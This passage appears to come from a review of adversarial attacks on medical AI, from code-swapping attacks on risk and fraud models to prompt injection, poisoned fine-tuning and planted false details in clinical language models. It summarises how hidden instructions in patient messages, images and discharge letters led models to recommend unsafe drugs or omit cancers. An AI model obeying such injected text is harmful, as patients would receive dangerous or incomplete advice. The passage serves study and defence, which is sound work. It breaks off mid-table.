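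When the attack changed about 3% of the grid, or 27 of its 912 entries, the network's prediction switched from survival to death for more than half of the patients it had correctly predicted would survive. No entry changed by more than 0.15, which would be 15 beats a minute if the heart rates in the data ran from 40 to 140. Switching predictions from death to survival was harder. The attack mostly altered recent measurements, and sodium was one of the two most susceptible measurements in both directions.

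Sun and colleagues suggest that doctors could use such rankings to decide how often to repeat a laboratory test. The experiment does not support this, because the attack picks the most harmful combination of errors, and ordinary laboratory errors would rarely combine that way. *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery* extends this work with an attack that exploits the order of events in intensive-care records.

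For a related attack in *RADAR*, Wang, Tang and colleagues tried to make altered measurements more realistic by adding a term that rewards a high value of N(x | x̃, I), a bell-shaped probability centred on the altered record x̃. But this probability depends only on the distance between the altered record and the original, so the term is another penalty on large changes. It doesn't measure whether the new blood pressure makes sense with the new heart rate.

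Measurements fall between pixels and codes. A sodium value can change by a small fraction, as a pixel can, but a record contains far fewer values than an image, and a doctor reads many of them one by one.

### A white-box attack on codes

In *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data*, An, Xiao and colleagues (2019) altered codes rather than measurements. Their white-box method, LAVA, uses information from inside the model to choose a small number of changes, and is designed to avoid those that would be easy to detect. It combines a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each code affects the output, with attention weights, which the model computes to set how much each visit or code counts.

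LAVA lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08 in attacks on models with attention weights. This measure is higher when a model finds more of the patients who have the disease and raises fewer false alarms. A perfect model scores 1, while random guessing scores roughly the share of patients with the disease, so the same score can be good for a rare disease and poor for a common one.

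Watson and Al Moubayed, in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, mistakenly describe this result as a fall in accuracy from 50% to 8%. They do report accuracy for their own run of LAVA, and they attacked a chest X-ray model in the same study.

| Model and task | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETAIN, death in intensive care | LAVA | 81% | 43% |
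| RETAIN, hypertension | LAVA | 73% | 44% |
| DenseNet-121, enlarged heart on X-ray | PGD | 82% | 0% |

RETAIN is a recurrent network with attention weights that reads a patient's visits from the latest to the earliest. The LAVA attack turned about 47% of its correct answers on mortality into wrong ones, and about 40% on hypertension, assuming that the patients RETAIN got wrong before the attack stayed wrong. The image model lost all of its correct answers because Watson and Al Moubayed let the PGD attack run until it had changed the answer for every image. LAVA was designed to make few changes, so these results are not a direct comparison of records with images.

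### Swapping codes within a disease category

The most informative experiment on codes is a black-box attack that limits which codes can replace which. In *MedAttacker*, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021) built three datasets from a health technology company's insurance claims, one each for heart failure, kidney disease and dementia. A quarter of the patients in each dataset had the disease, and the average patient had about 40 visits, with four or five codes per visit.

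The attacker can run the model on any record and see its risk score. MedAttacker then works as follows:

1. For each visit, the attacker compares the model's score on the history up to and including that visit with its score on the history before it. If the score is 0.40 after four visits and 0.55 after five, the fifth visit contributes 0.15.
2. For each code, the attacker deletes it and notes how much the score changes.
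3. The attacker turns these numbers into probabilities and draws a visit at random, then a code from that visit. Visits and codes that matter more to the score are more likely to come up.
4. The attacker tries up to ten other codes from the same disease category in place of the chosen code and keeps the one that moves the score most.
5. The attacker repeats the draw, up to a limit of five swaps.
6. Over many attempts, the attacker raises the probabilities of the visits and codes whose replacement moved the score most. This is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward.

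The random draws are there because a greedy search can miss the best set of five swaps.

Ye and colleagues attacked RETAIN, SAnD and HiTANet. SAnD is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, and processes all the visits in parallel. HiTANet also uses the time between visits. The table gives the attack success rate with five swaps and at most 20 visits open to attack.

| Attack and model | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
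|---|---|---|---|
| MedAttacker on HiTANet | 23.1% | 21.9% | 26.8% |
| MedAttacker on RETAIN | 9.0% | 8.8% | 14.7% |
| MedAttacker on SAnD | 3.5% | 12.9% | 4.4% |
| MedAttacker, average | 11.8% | 14.6% | 15.3% |
| PWWS, average | 10.5% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Random swaps, average | 1.0% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Random swaps almost never changed the answer, so these models tolerate ordinary coding variation within a category quite well. Five deliberately chosen swaps changed it more than ten times as often. Most of this effect came from testing substitutes on the model rather than from reinforcement learning. PWWS, a simpler attack that Ye and colleagues borrowed from research on text, came within 1.3 percentage points of MedAttacker's average on every dataset.

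These percentages are shares of the whole test set, which includes patients the model had already misclassified, for whom no attack could count as a success. The attack success rate among correctly classified patients would be higher. Ye and colleagues do not report the models' accuracy, so we can't calculate that rate exactly, but we can set an upper limit. A model that predicted "no disease" for everyone would be right for 75% of the patients. If the three models did at least that well, the attack success rates among correctly classified patients were at most a third higher than those in the table. The highest would rise from 26.8% to no more than 35.8%.

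The totals also combine attacks that hide a disease with attacks that invent one. The attack changed RETAIN's prediction for 166 of the 1,848 patients in the heart-failure test set. Probably about 460 of the 1,848 had the disease. If all the successes were among them, the attack could hide heart failure in roughly 36% of the patients who had it. If the successes were spread evenly across the test set, the figure would be only 9%. The paper doesn't report hidden and invented diagnoses separately, although an insurer and a patient would care about different ones.

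The cap of ten substitutes lowers the success rates. Ye and colleagues took their categories from a standard scheme that sorts the thousands of ICD-9 codes into fewer than 300 groups, so many groups contain well over ten codes. To save time, the program picked ten codes at random from each larger group, so it could miss the most damaging one. The success rates are therefore a minimum for what five swaps within a category could achieve.

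### Are transformers safer?

Ye and colleagues advised developers to build risk models from transformers. In the heart-failure and dementia datasets, MedAttacker succeeded against SAnD, a transformer, for fewer than 5% of patients, compared with 9.0% and 14.7% against RETAIN, a recurrent network. They suggested that a recurrent network passes an error on from one visit to the next, while a transformer processes the visits in parallel.

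Their kidney-disease results contradict this. MedAttacker succeeded against SAnD for 12.9% of patients and against RETAIN for 8.8%. PWWS also succeeded more often against SAnD (14.2%) than against RETAIN (9.1%), and even random swaps did more damage to SAnD. HiTANet, the most vulnerable model on all three datasets, also contains a transformer.

Even on the two datasets that fit the advice, a low attack success rate doesn't show that a model is robust. SAnD may have classified fewer patients correctly, which would leave fewer to attack, or its scores may have been further from the threshold. Ye and colleagues (2022) left the advice out of the published version of the paper.

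### Why the success rates are lower than for images

White-box PGD reduced the accuracy of Finlayson and colleagues' image models to zero, while MedAttacker changed the prediction for 12% to 15% of patients on average. MedAttacker's lack of access to the model's internals doesn't explain this gap. Ye and colleagues tested this by running LAVA, which has that access, against RETAIN. LAVA succeeded for 12.3% of the heart-failure patients, 10.9% of the kidney patients and 11.4% of the dementia patients. MedAttacker did slightly worse than LAVA on the first two datasets and better on the third.

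In the heart-failure attack on HiTANet, the success rate depended on the number of visits open to attack as well as the number of swaps allowed. When Ye and colleagues raised the limit from five swaps to 15, the success rate rose from 23.1% to 30.5%. Keeping the limit at five but opening 40 visits to attack instead of 20 raised it to 31.3%.

MedAttacker probably succeeded less often than the white-box attack in the heart-failure experiment by Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) mainly because its replacement codes had to stay within disease categories. The white-box attacker could add or remove any code and succeeded on 98% of records with about two changes, while MedAttacker was allowed more changes. However, the two experiments also used different patients, models and search methods. Measuring the effect of the category rule would require running the same attack on the same model with and without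 it. It is also unclear whether LAVA had to obey the rule when Ye and colleagues ran it. If it did not, its low success rate is evidence against this explanation.

A better search might also raise the figures. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) introduces a search method called FEAT for inputs made up of categories. It most often returns to the changes that have worked well so far, while still trying others. FEAT took between a tenth and a third of the computing time of earlier attacks and needed fewer changes. But it uses gradients to shortlist changes, and it has no medical rules, so a user would have to supply them.

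### Whether the altered record describes the same patient

Ye and colleagues chose substitute codes from the same category to keep the altered record close in meaning to the original. In their published example, HiTANet gave a patient with six visits a heart-failure score of 0.70. Three substitutions reduced the score to 0.33, which changed the prediction to "no heart failure".

| Visit | Original code | Replacement |
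|---|---|---|
| 2 | 305.00, alcohol abuse | 303.93, alcohol dependence in remission |
| 5 | 724.2, lumbago | 723.8, other syndromes of the neck region |
| 5 | 496, chronic airway obstruction | 491.8, other chronic bronchitis |

Replacing the code for alcohol abuse with one for alcohol dependence in remission changes a current drinking problem into a past, more serious one. It also makes the record inconsistent, because the alcohol abuse code remains at visits 3 and 4, so the record shows dependence in remission followed by active abuse.

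The replacement for lumbago moves the complaint from the lower back to the neck. A person can have both complaints, but a physiotherapist would treat a different part of the body for each.

The lung codes are the closest pair. Chronic bronchitis can cause chronic airway obstruction, and coders use 496 when the doctor has not recorded a more specific form. The new code may be true of this patient, but an auditor would reject it without a note that supports it.

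At least one of the three changes, and probably all of them, makes the record false, so the altered record fails label preservation. HiTANet's new answer still isn't reasonable, because the patient still belongs to the heart-failure group and having pain in the neck instead of the back is no reason to expect a healthier heart. Recovery from a drinking problem might lower the risk somewhat, but is unlikely to justify halving the score. Ye and colleagues write that the codes they replaced are closely related to heart failure, which is doubtful for lumbago. If a code for back pain has much influence on a heart-failure score, the model has probably learned an accidental pattern in the claims.

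The example is therefore good evidence that the model is fragile, but it does little to show that a doctor or biller could exploit it while telling the truth. The paper's success rates don't show how often that would be possible, because nobody checked how many of the altered records a coder could have defended from the patient's chart. Such a check would be manageable, since at five swaps each, the 218 successful attacks on SAnD's kidney predictions would involve about a thousand pairs of codes at most.

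### Adding and removing codes

Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024), in *SurvAttack*, let the attacker add and remove codes as well as replace them. They targeted survival models, which estimate the time until an event, in this case acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function). The hospital data covered 77,809 patients, with an average of five visits and 66 diagnosis and drug codes.

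To keep the changes medically sensible, the researchers required each new code to be a close relative of an existing one in the official classification and to occur often in patients who had the existing code. The second requirement excludes pairs such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes, which are neighbours in the classification but almost never occur together. The whole altered record also had to stay similar to the original. A neural network turned each record into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, had to be at least 0.90.

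SurvAttack gives every possible addition or removal a score,

h = ΔF · e^(λ·SI),

where ΔF is the change in the predicted survival time and SI is the similarity after the edit. The exponential favours edits that leave the record more similar. The attacker makes the edits in order of their scores, keeps those that help, and stops when the prediction has moved far enough or the similarity limit is reached. When a removal comes up, the program also considers replacing the code. The attacker needs only the model's predictions, and an attack on one patient took about 18 seconds.

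The main measure was the concordance index, or c-index, which is the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The attack altered the records of 3,549 patients and reduced the c-index of four models from between 0.62 and 0.71 to less than 0.09, so they put more than 90% of the pairs in the wrong order. Random edits reduced the c-index only to 0.64 for CoxCC and 0.56 for DeepSurv, two of the four models.

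These results look as bad as those for images, but they depend heavily on the mix of patients in the test. Only 565 of the 3,549 patients developed kidney injury during the study. The other 2,984 are called censored because observation ended before any injury occurred. The attack moved the predictions for censored patients towards an early injury and those for injured patients towards a late one. There are up to 1.7 million pairs with one patient from each group and only about 159,000 pairs of two injured patients, so reversing the predicted order of the two groups is enough to ruin the index.

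When Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues tested the models on the injured patients alone, CoxCC's c-index fell under attack from 0.55 to 0.46 and DeepSurv's from 0.55 to 0.41. Guessing would score 0.5, so both models went from barely better than guessing to somewhat worse. The paper's figures for the other two models seem to be under the wrong headings, because three pre-attack values that must be identical are different. If the figures are put in the likely order, they show the same pattern.

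The attack also relied on the injured patients' true survival times, which nobody has in practice. The program sorted the patients by these times and used them to decide which way to push each prediction. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might know which patients are urgent from a doctor's early judgement, but that is much less precise than knowing when each injury will happen.

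The similarity limit was also loose. In one example, SurvAttack made 11 changes to a record of 44 codes (five additions, four replacements and two removals), and the similarity was still 0.96. The network that measured similarity had learned to predict survival, so it may score two records as similar when they imply a similar outlook, even if they list different illnesses. One replacement changed a barbiturate code to a benzodiazepine code in the same family of sedatives, so the record listed a drug that the patient had not received.

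SurvAttack most often added the code for a heart attack, in 12.4% of attacks. Acute ischaemic heart disease and acute myocarditis were also among the five diagnoses it added most often. The researchers point out that a heart attack makes acute kidney injury 2.6 times as likely, so a model should predict an earlier injury when SurvAttack adds that code. These correct responses still count towards the fall in the c-index, even though the error is in the record.

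The rule about codes that occur together makes this kind of forgery more convincing. Many patients with chronic heart disease have heart attacks, so a new heart-attack code looks natural in their records even when it is false.

### Answers to a medical questionnaire

Structured inputs also include survey answers. Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, attacked a system that chooses which health questions to ask and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. The system draws on 50 possible answers from a US national health survey. An altered answer can change both the prediction and which question comes next.

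Liu ran six white-box attacks on 1,000 people whom the system had classified correctly. Answers ranged from −1 to 1, and the perturbation budget from 0.1 to 2.0. The one-step attack succeeded for 33% of people on average, and AutoAttack, which combines four methods, for 65%. These averages include the largest budget, at which the attacker could change any answer to any other. Liu concedes that turning a 20-year-old into a 60-year-old would be easy to notice. AutoAttack's success rate never fell below 36.5%, but at the smallest budget a yes-or-no answer can shift by only 0.1, which doesn't correspond to any answer a person could give.

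Liu used 247 medical rules intended to keep the altered answers plausible, and reports a 97.6% success rate. That is the share of combinations of attack and budget (41 of 42) that passed a check on the permitted range of values, not the share of altered questionnaires that a doctor would find believable.

Liu also concludes that models reading tables of medical data are more vulnerable than models reading images, but the comparison uses the wrong figure for images. It puts the success rate of Finlayson and colleagues' attacks at 15% to 25%, but their white-box attacks left all three image models with an accuracy of zero. With that result, the comparison suggests that the image models are more vulnerable.

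### Fraud detectors and payment models

The experiments on disease risk are only indirect evidence about billing. Risk models predict what will happen to a patient, but whether a claim is fraudulent depends on whether the provider delivered the service and the patient needed it, which the codes on the claim may not show. The attacker's task also differs, because a dishonest biller has to get a claim past the detector while keeping it fraudulent and still making money from it.

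In *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, Pang and Li (2025) attacked a detector of this kind by modifying real insurance records and claims. They used a generative adversarial network, the type of paired network Zhou and colleagues used to edit mammograms. The attacker knew neither the detector's training data nor its inner workings. Pang and Li report that 99% of the fraudulent cases they generated passed as legitimate.

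The 99% success rate is far above MedAttacker's 12% to 15%, and it is the most direct evidence that a model that screens payments can fail under attack. But how much the rate means depends on which changes the attack allows. If a generator can alter the billed amount, the diagnosis or the number of visits, it can turn a suspicious claim into an ordinary one. The detector would then be right to pass it, and the biller might gain nothing. A modified claim is an adversarial example only if it still bills for the same false service and at least roughly the same payment. The 99% figure alone doesn't show that the modified claims met this condition.

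The correct answer is different for a model that decides on payment, because it depends on the insurer's contract, as in the metabolic syndrome claim from the *Science* article. An insurer could test such a model on claims that auditors have already settled. It would list every set of codes that an honest coder could defend from each patient's chart, then count how often the choice among them changes the decision. The test would limit code changes to those the chart supports, instead of using disease categories and similarity scores, and that is the one limit that matters for truthful recoding. It wouldn't require a sophisticated attack, since a claim with five codes and three defensible versions of each has only 243 combinations to try.

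## Experiments on language models that read patient records

A fraud detector or a heart-failure model has a fixed set of possible answers, so an attacker can only push it from one to another. A general language model answers in free text, and an attacker who gets text into its input can try to dictate that answer, down to the name of the drug it recommends.

### Instructions and data in one text

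When a doctor asks such a model about a patient, the software combines the developer's instructions (s), the doctor's question (q) and the record (r) into one long text. The model then produces its answer one word or word fragment at a time, choosing each according to

P(next word | s, q, r, the answer so far).

The software puts markers between the developer's instructions and other people's data, and developers train the model to give most weight to the instructions. But the markers are part of the text the model reads, and the trained model only tends to favor the instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of models that read web pages, attributes prompt injection to the lack of a reliable boundary between the instructions and the data. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation for clinical models in *What the model knows but does not say*.

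A sentence in r that looks as though it belongs in s may therefore work as a command. Anyone who writes a referral letter can insert one without gradients or a surrogate model. The number of changed words is also not a useful perturbation budget here. One added sentence is a tiny change to a record of several thousand words, but its purpose is obvious to anyone who reads it, so the attack works best where nobody reads the original.

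### Rewordings, false statements and commands

| Change to the record | Example | Same clinical facts? | Adversarial example? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rewording | "Heart attack" becomes "myocardial infarction" | Yes | Yes, if the answer becomes wrong |
| False clinical statement | Someone adds an allergy the patient does not have | No | Usually not |
| Prompt injection | Someone adds an instruction to leave out a diagnosis | Yes | Yes, if the model obeys |

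Researchers tested BERT models on text reworded with typos and synonyms. Medical experiments on general-purpose language models have mostly used false statements and injected commands instead.

A command inserted into a record can leave the correct label unchanged because it states nothing about the patient. The cancer is still in the letter, so a summary that omits it is wrong. A false statement about the patient, however, usually changes the correct answer. If someone adds a false penicillin allergy to a chart and the model advises against penicillin, the model has correctly read a forged record, as with the edited mammograms.

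There are two exceptions. The first is a false statement that is impossible, such as a result from a laboratory test that does not exist. A competent reader should reject it, so a model that interprets the result is wrong about the altered record, even though that record no longer describes the same facts as the original. The second occurs in systems where the software gives the model a separate list of verified facts and instructs it to decide on those alone. A false claim elsewhere in the input then does not change the right answer, so a model that acts on the claim has failed on a true adversarial example.

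### Commands added to a patient's message

Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, a trial published in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025. They wrote 12 scenarios in which the patient's second message was a request for treatment. To test an injection, a program added hidden text to that message, meant to make the model recommend a particular unsuitable substance, such as red ginseng for a patient with active bleeding, oxycodone for a tension headache or thalidomide in pregnancy. The researchers then checked what the model recommended. They ran every scenario three times on each model with the injection and three times without it, for a total of 216 dialogues.

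The injection led the models to give the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 dialogues (94.4%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it every time, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 dialogues. Without an injection, the models gave an unsafe recommendation in 4 of 108 dialogues. The 108 attacked dialogues contain only 36 different pairings of a scenario with a model, so they are less varied than 108 different pairings would be.

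The article reports success in 33 of 36 runs (91.7%) for the most dangerous scenarios and 42 of 45 (93.3%) for the next level down. It seems to have swapped these two results, because it lists five scenarios at the most dangerous level and four at the next, which at nine runs each makes 45 and 36 runs respectively.

Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the bad advice was still present in 75 of the 108 dialogues. For opioids, it persisted in 18 of 36 attacked dialogues, but this count overstates the effect of the attack because the models also gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice in 10 of the 36 dialogues without an injection.

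Some of the injections contained invented meta-analyses or guideline extracts, so the trial can't separate how often models followed commands from how often they accepted false evidence. It also placed the hidden text in the patient's own message, so it didn't test how models respond to instructions in a medical record.

In a follow-up, Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated malicious code in the patient's web browser that added the hidden text to the first message. They tried only the thalidomide scenario, five times per model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug all five times and Claude 4.5 Sonnet four times. Five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, by the usual 95% confidence interval. The threat model is also odd, because an attacker whose code can rewrite an outgoing message can often rewrite the reply on the screen too, and so may not need to fool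 the model.

Simulated dialogues like these don't establish how a deployed product would respond. A product adds its own instructions and may filter messages or send the advice to a clinician first. It may also read more untrusted text than the simulation did, giving an attacker more opportunities. No patients took part, so the trial can't measure how many would act on the advice. They could buy red ginseng in a shop but would need a prescription for oxycodone or thalidomide. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all six models, and the newer ones may be more or less vulnerable.

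### Malicious instructions and poisoned training

In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave models real, unaltered notes from the MIMIC-III hospital database. One attack changed the instructions that accompanied each note, and the other fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on examples with harmful answers. The goal was to make the models discourage vaccination, recommend dangerous drug combinations and order unnecessary scans. The table gives the share of patients for whom each model made a recommendation.

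| Model | Vaccine: normal | Vaccine: malicious instructions | Vaccine: poisoned training | Dangerous drugs: normal | Dangerous drugs: malicious instructions | Dangerous drugs: poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 6.5% | 20.4% | 1.0% | 61.2% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 80.6% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.5% | 2.5% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 86.0% | 94.5% |
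| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 36.0% | 11.9% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 11.4% | 74.1% |

Neither attack produces an adversarial example in the sense used here. Fine-tuning on harmful answers is poisoning, and the model given malicious instructions followed the part of its input that is meant to control its behavior. An outsider who can only write a letter for the patient's file can't make either change, but a dishonest employee of a software supplier might be able to.

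PMC-LLaMA, a model specialised in medicine, followed the malicious instructions much less often than the other models. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its poor ability to interpret instructions of any kind, so a low attack success rate may mean only that a model interprets instructions badly. The ability to follow instructions makes a language model useful for reading records, but also easier to manipulate. Yang and colleagues also found that newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-4o was no more resistant than GPT-4, and Llama-3.3 was more vulnerable than the Llama-2 models.

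A hospital would struggle to detect the poisoned models by testing them on medical questions. The GPT-4o model trained to recommend dangerous drugs scored 80.2% on MedQA, a set of exam questions, compared with 80.8% for a version trained on clean answers. The gap was larger on PubMedQA, a set of questions about research papers, where the poisoned model scored 61.2% and the clean one 67.7%. But a clean model trained for a different task scored 61.6%, so the low score wouldn't have identified the poisoned one.

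### Instructions written into images

The commands can also be written in an image. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used 18 images of confirmed cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. They asked four commercial models to describe each image, and made 594 attempts to get them to ignore the tumour, using an instruction in the prompt, in the image itself or in the image shown before it.

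| Model | Tumours missed without injection | Tumours missed with injection | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 67% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 51% |

The attack success rate in this study is roughly the rise in missed tumours as a share of all images, including those the model would have got wrong anyway. If each model still missed the tumours it missed without an injection, the attack hid about half of the tumours that the Claude models would otherwise have found, and about 86% of those that GPT-4o and Reka Core would have found.

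The tumour is still in the image, so these are adversarial examples, and they are much easier to make than pixel-level attacks on image classifiers because the attacker only has to write a sentence. Writing the instruction in a colour close to the background, so that a person would overlook it, made no clear difference to how many tumours GPT-4o and Reka Core missed. The share missed fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because those two models often overlooked the instruction too.

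Every image in the oncology study contained a cancer, so the study could not test for false alarms. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested for both missed findings and false alarms by adding false captions to videos of operations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 100% to 77% when clips with visible bleeding were captioned as having none, and from 90% to 67% when clips without bleeding were captioned as having some. On the clips without bleeding, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL, an open model, fell from 70% to 3%. Each of these comparisons used ten clips.

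A caption about bleeding is a false statement rather than a command, but the video contradicts it, so the correct answer stays the same. Across 100 clips and eight kinds of task, captions that stayed on screen throughout lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 80% to 50% and that of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. Brief captions did less damage. Captions disguised as ordinary device information also tended to be less effective than conspicuous ones, although both misled o4-mini-high equally often. These models, too, now have successors.

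### Instructions hidden in discharge letters

Hauke and colleagues ran the closest test of an attack through the record itself, hiding instructions in 50 real discharge letters. They gave the letters to Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In one experiment, the instruction was to recommend nifedipine, a common blood-pressure drug. The model recommended the drug in 35 of 50 cases when the letter had a false style guide in the middle, and in all 50 when it contained text imitating the markers that separate the parts of a conversation. It never recommended nifedipine when it read the unaltered letters.

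The answers to the style guide often revealed its presence, because 30 of the 50 justified nifedipine by citing a prescribing note from the institution. None of the answers to the imitation markers mentioned an instruction. They presented nifedipine as one suitable drug among others, so a doctor would have had little reason to look for an attack.

In another experiment, the instructions told the model to leave out diseases. The model's summary of one unaltered letter named the patient's kidney cancer, while its summary of the altered letter gave general reassurance. Two physicians who assessed only the answers flagged almost none of those with omissions. A doctor who also read the letter would notice that the cancer was missing, but people ask for a summary to avoid reading the letter.

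This experiment satisfies label preservation and needs only the access that an outside clinic already has. It is better evidence about patient records than the trial of patient dialogues, even though it tested open models rather than the leading commercial products. The harm is less certain, because nifedipine is a reasonable drug for many patients and the study counted recommendations without establishing how many would have hurt the patient.

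### False details planted in clinical cases

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested whether six language models would treat invented medical details as real. They wrote 300 medical queries, each with one invented detail, such as a blood test called "serum neurostatin" or a sign called "cardiac spiral sign". HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* reports that the models treated the invention as real in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. The models often added a confident explanation of it. Mount Sinai, the hospital group where several of the researchers work, said in *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that a single misleading phrase can prompt an entirely wrong answer.

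The invented details were impossible, so accepting them was an error by the models. The error rates don't apply to plausible falsehoods. Nobody could tell from the text alone that a potassium level in a patient's record was invented, so a model that accepted it would not have misread the record. The rates also count any elaboration on the invented detail, whether or not it would have affected treatment.

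A later study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, moved the test to real hospital documents. According to Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, researchers added one fabricated recommendation to discharge summaries from the MIMIC database, and tested health myths from Reddit and short clinical scenarios. The press release gives the totals as nine models and more than a million prompts, while Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, gives them as 20 models and over three million. Both say the models repeated false claims, and Dennstädt adds that professional clinical language misled them most. This is a weakness in models that read medical records, which are written almost entirely in that language.

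*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, classifies the tests by Omar and by Clusmann as not mimicking real clinical situations, because both involve intentional misrepresentation. This is a fair objection to using their figures to estimate everyday error, but a weaker one to using them to study attacks, since attackers misrepresent things on purpose.

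### Harm as a separate measurement

A model can obey an injected instruction without endangering anyone, for example by citing a false guideline while still giving the right dose. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, built a benchmark that tries to separate such cases from dangerous ones. A language model scores each answer for severity from 0 to 4. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that lead to a score of 2 or more. The clinical harm event rate, or CHER, uses a higher threshold:

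CHER₃ = (number of attacks with severity 3 or 4) / (number of attacks).

The two figures come from the same scale, so "attack success" in MPIB means at least moderate harm, not just that the model followed the injected instruction. The benchmark includes direct injection, where the instruction is in the user's question, and indirect injection, where it is in a document the software retrieved to help the model answer, such as a false guideline update.

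| Model | Direct: moderate harm or worse | Direct: severe harm | Indirect: moderate harm or worse | Indirect: severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron-70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |
| Average of all 13 models | 88.6% | 79.9% | 66.3% | 28.0% |

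Indirect attacks succeeded equally often against Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but led to severe harm in 1.6% of cases for one and 37.5% for the other. A hospital that compared only attack success rates would consider the two models equally safe. Lee, Jang and Choi found that moderate failures under indirect injection more often involved framing, citations or formatting than advice a patient could act on. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) object similarly to plain error counts in orthodontics, because an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol have different consequences for a clinician who relies on them.

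The absolute rates in MPIB are uncertain. Only 1,226 of its 9,697 items are attacks, and the reported rates seem to rest on 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks per model. The scoring model returned a usable verdict for 72.8% of the answers to attacks, and the benchmark counts the rest as unsafe. Some of the severe harm in the table may therefore reflect formatting failures by the scorer. Such failures can't explain Qwen-2.5-32B's low figure, which corresponds to a single case, but they could inflate the other models' figures. A different language model agreed with the original scorer on whether an indirect attack had caused severe harm in 75.0% to 78.5% of cases. Two physicians who scored 300 answers agreed with each other on severe harm 97.3% of the time.

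Direct attacks did more damage than indirect ones for every model, which suggests that trials with hidden text in the user's message overstate the danger from text in the record. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets used different questions, drawn from medical exams and research abstracts. None of the items is a patient's record, and all 13 models are open-weight ones. The indirect rates also assume that the software has already retrieved the false document. The risk in practice would be

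P(severe harm) = P(retrieved) × P(severe harm | retrieved),

and MPIB estimates only the last factor. An instruction in the patient's own chart is different in this respect, since software that summarises the whole chart will always read it.

### Failures without an attacker

Language models also make many errors on patient records that nobody has tampered with. In *EHR-RobustGym*, Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave models access to a database of 365,000 patients and asked questions in pairs. The record supports an answer to one question in each pair. The other question differs in a single condition that leaves it with no supported answer, and the model has to recognise this and show the evidence. Seven large models succeeded on an average of 62.2% of the supported questions and 37.9% of the unsupported ones.

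Qiao and colleagues call the unsupported questions "noise", but they changed only the questions, not the database. One question was about the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium exceeded a certain level. There was no such dose, because the only insulin was given at 09:00 and the potassium result came at 10:00, but a model answered with the 09:00 dose.

The size of the drop varied widely. Kimi-K2.5 fell from 82.4% to 37.1%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 78.3% to 55.8%. A rule changed these questions without searching for the version most likely to fool each model, so the drop is not an attack success rate. It is still a useful comparison, because a loss of 24 percentage points is about as large as some losses under attack. Researchers who find low accuracy on altered records therefore need to test the model on equally difficult records that were not attacked before they attribute the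 result to an attack.

As in Omar and colleagues' test, the model accepts a false premise and bases its answer on it. A doctor who misremembers the order of events could cause the same error as someone who plants a false premise deliberately.

### Models that approve or deny requests

An insurer could use a language model to decide whether a request meets its written criteria. Yao, Yang and colleagues tested models in this role in November 2026 (*The Follow-Up Effect*, 2026). Their cases concern retail and insurance claims, university administration and retail banking, not medicine. Each model received the criteria, a sheet of verified facts, and a customer's note labelled as unverified. In 130 requests, the sheet recorded that one required item was missing, so the correct decision was to deny the request.

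The customer then claimed to have the missing item. In one case, a home insurer required proof of ownership for broken kitchen goods, and the customer said a receipt was attached when it wasn't. The verified facts had not changed, so the right answer was still to deny the claim, and a model that approved it had failed on an adversarial example. The table shows how often models approved requests they had denied at first, depending on where the same false statement appeared.

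| Model | Only note on a new request | Second note in the original request | Separate message after a neutral reply | Separate message after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
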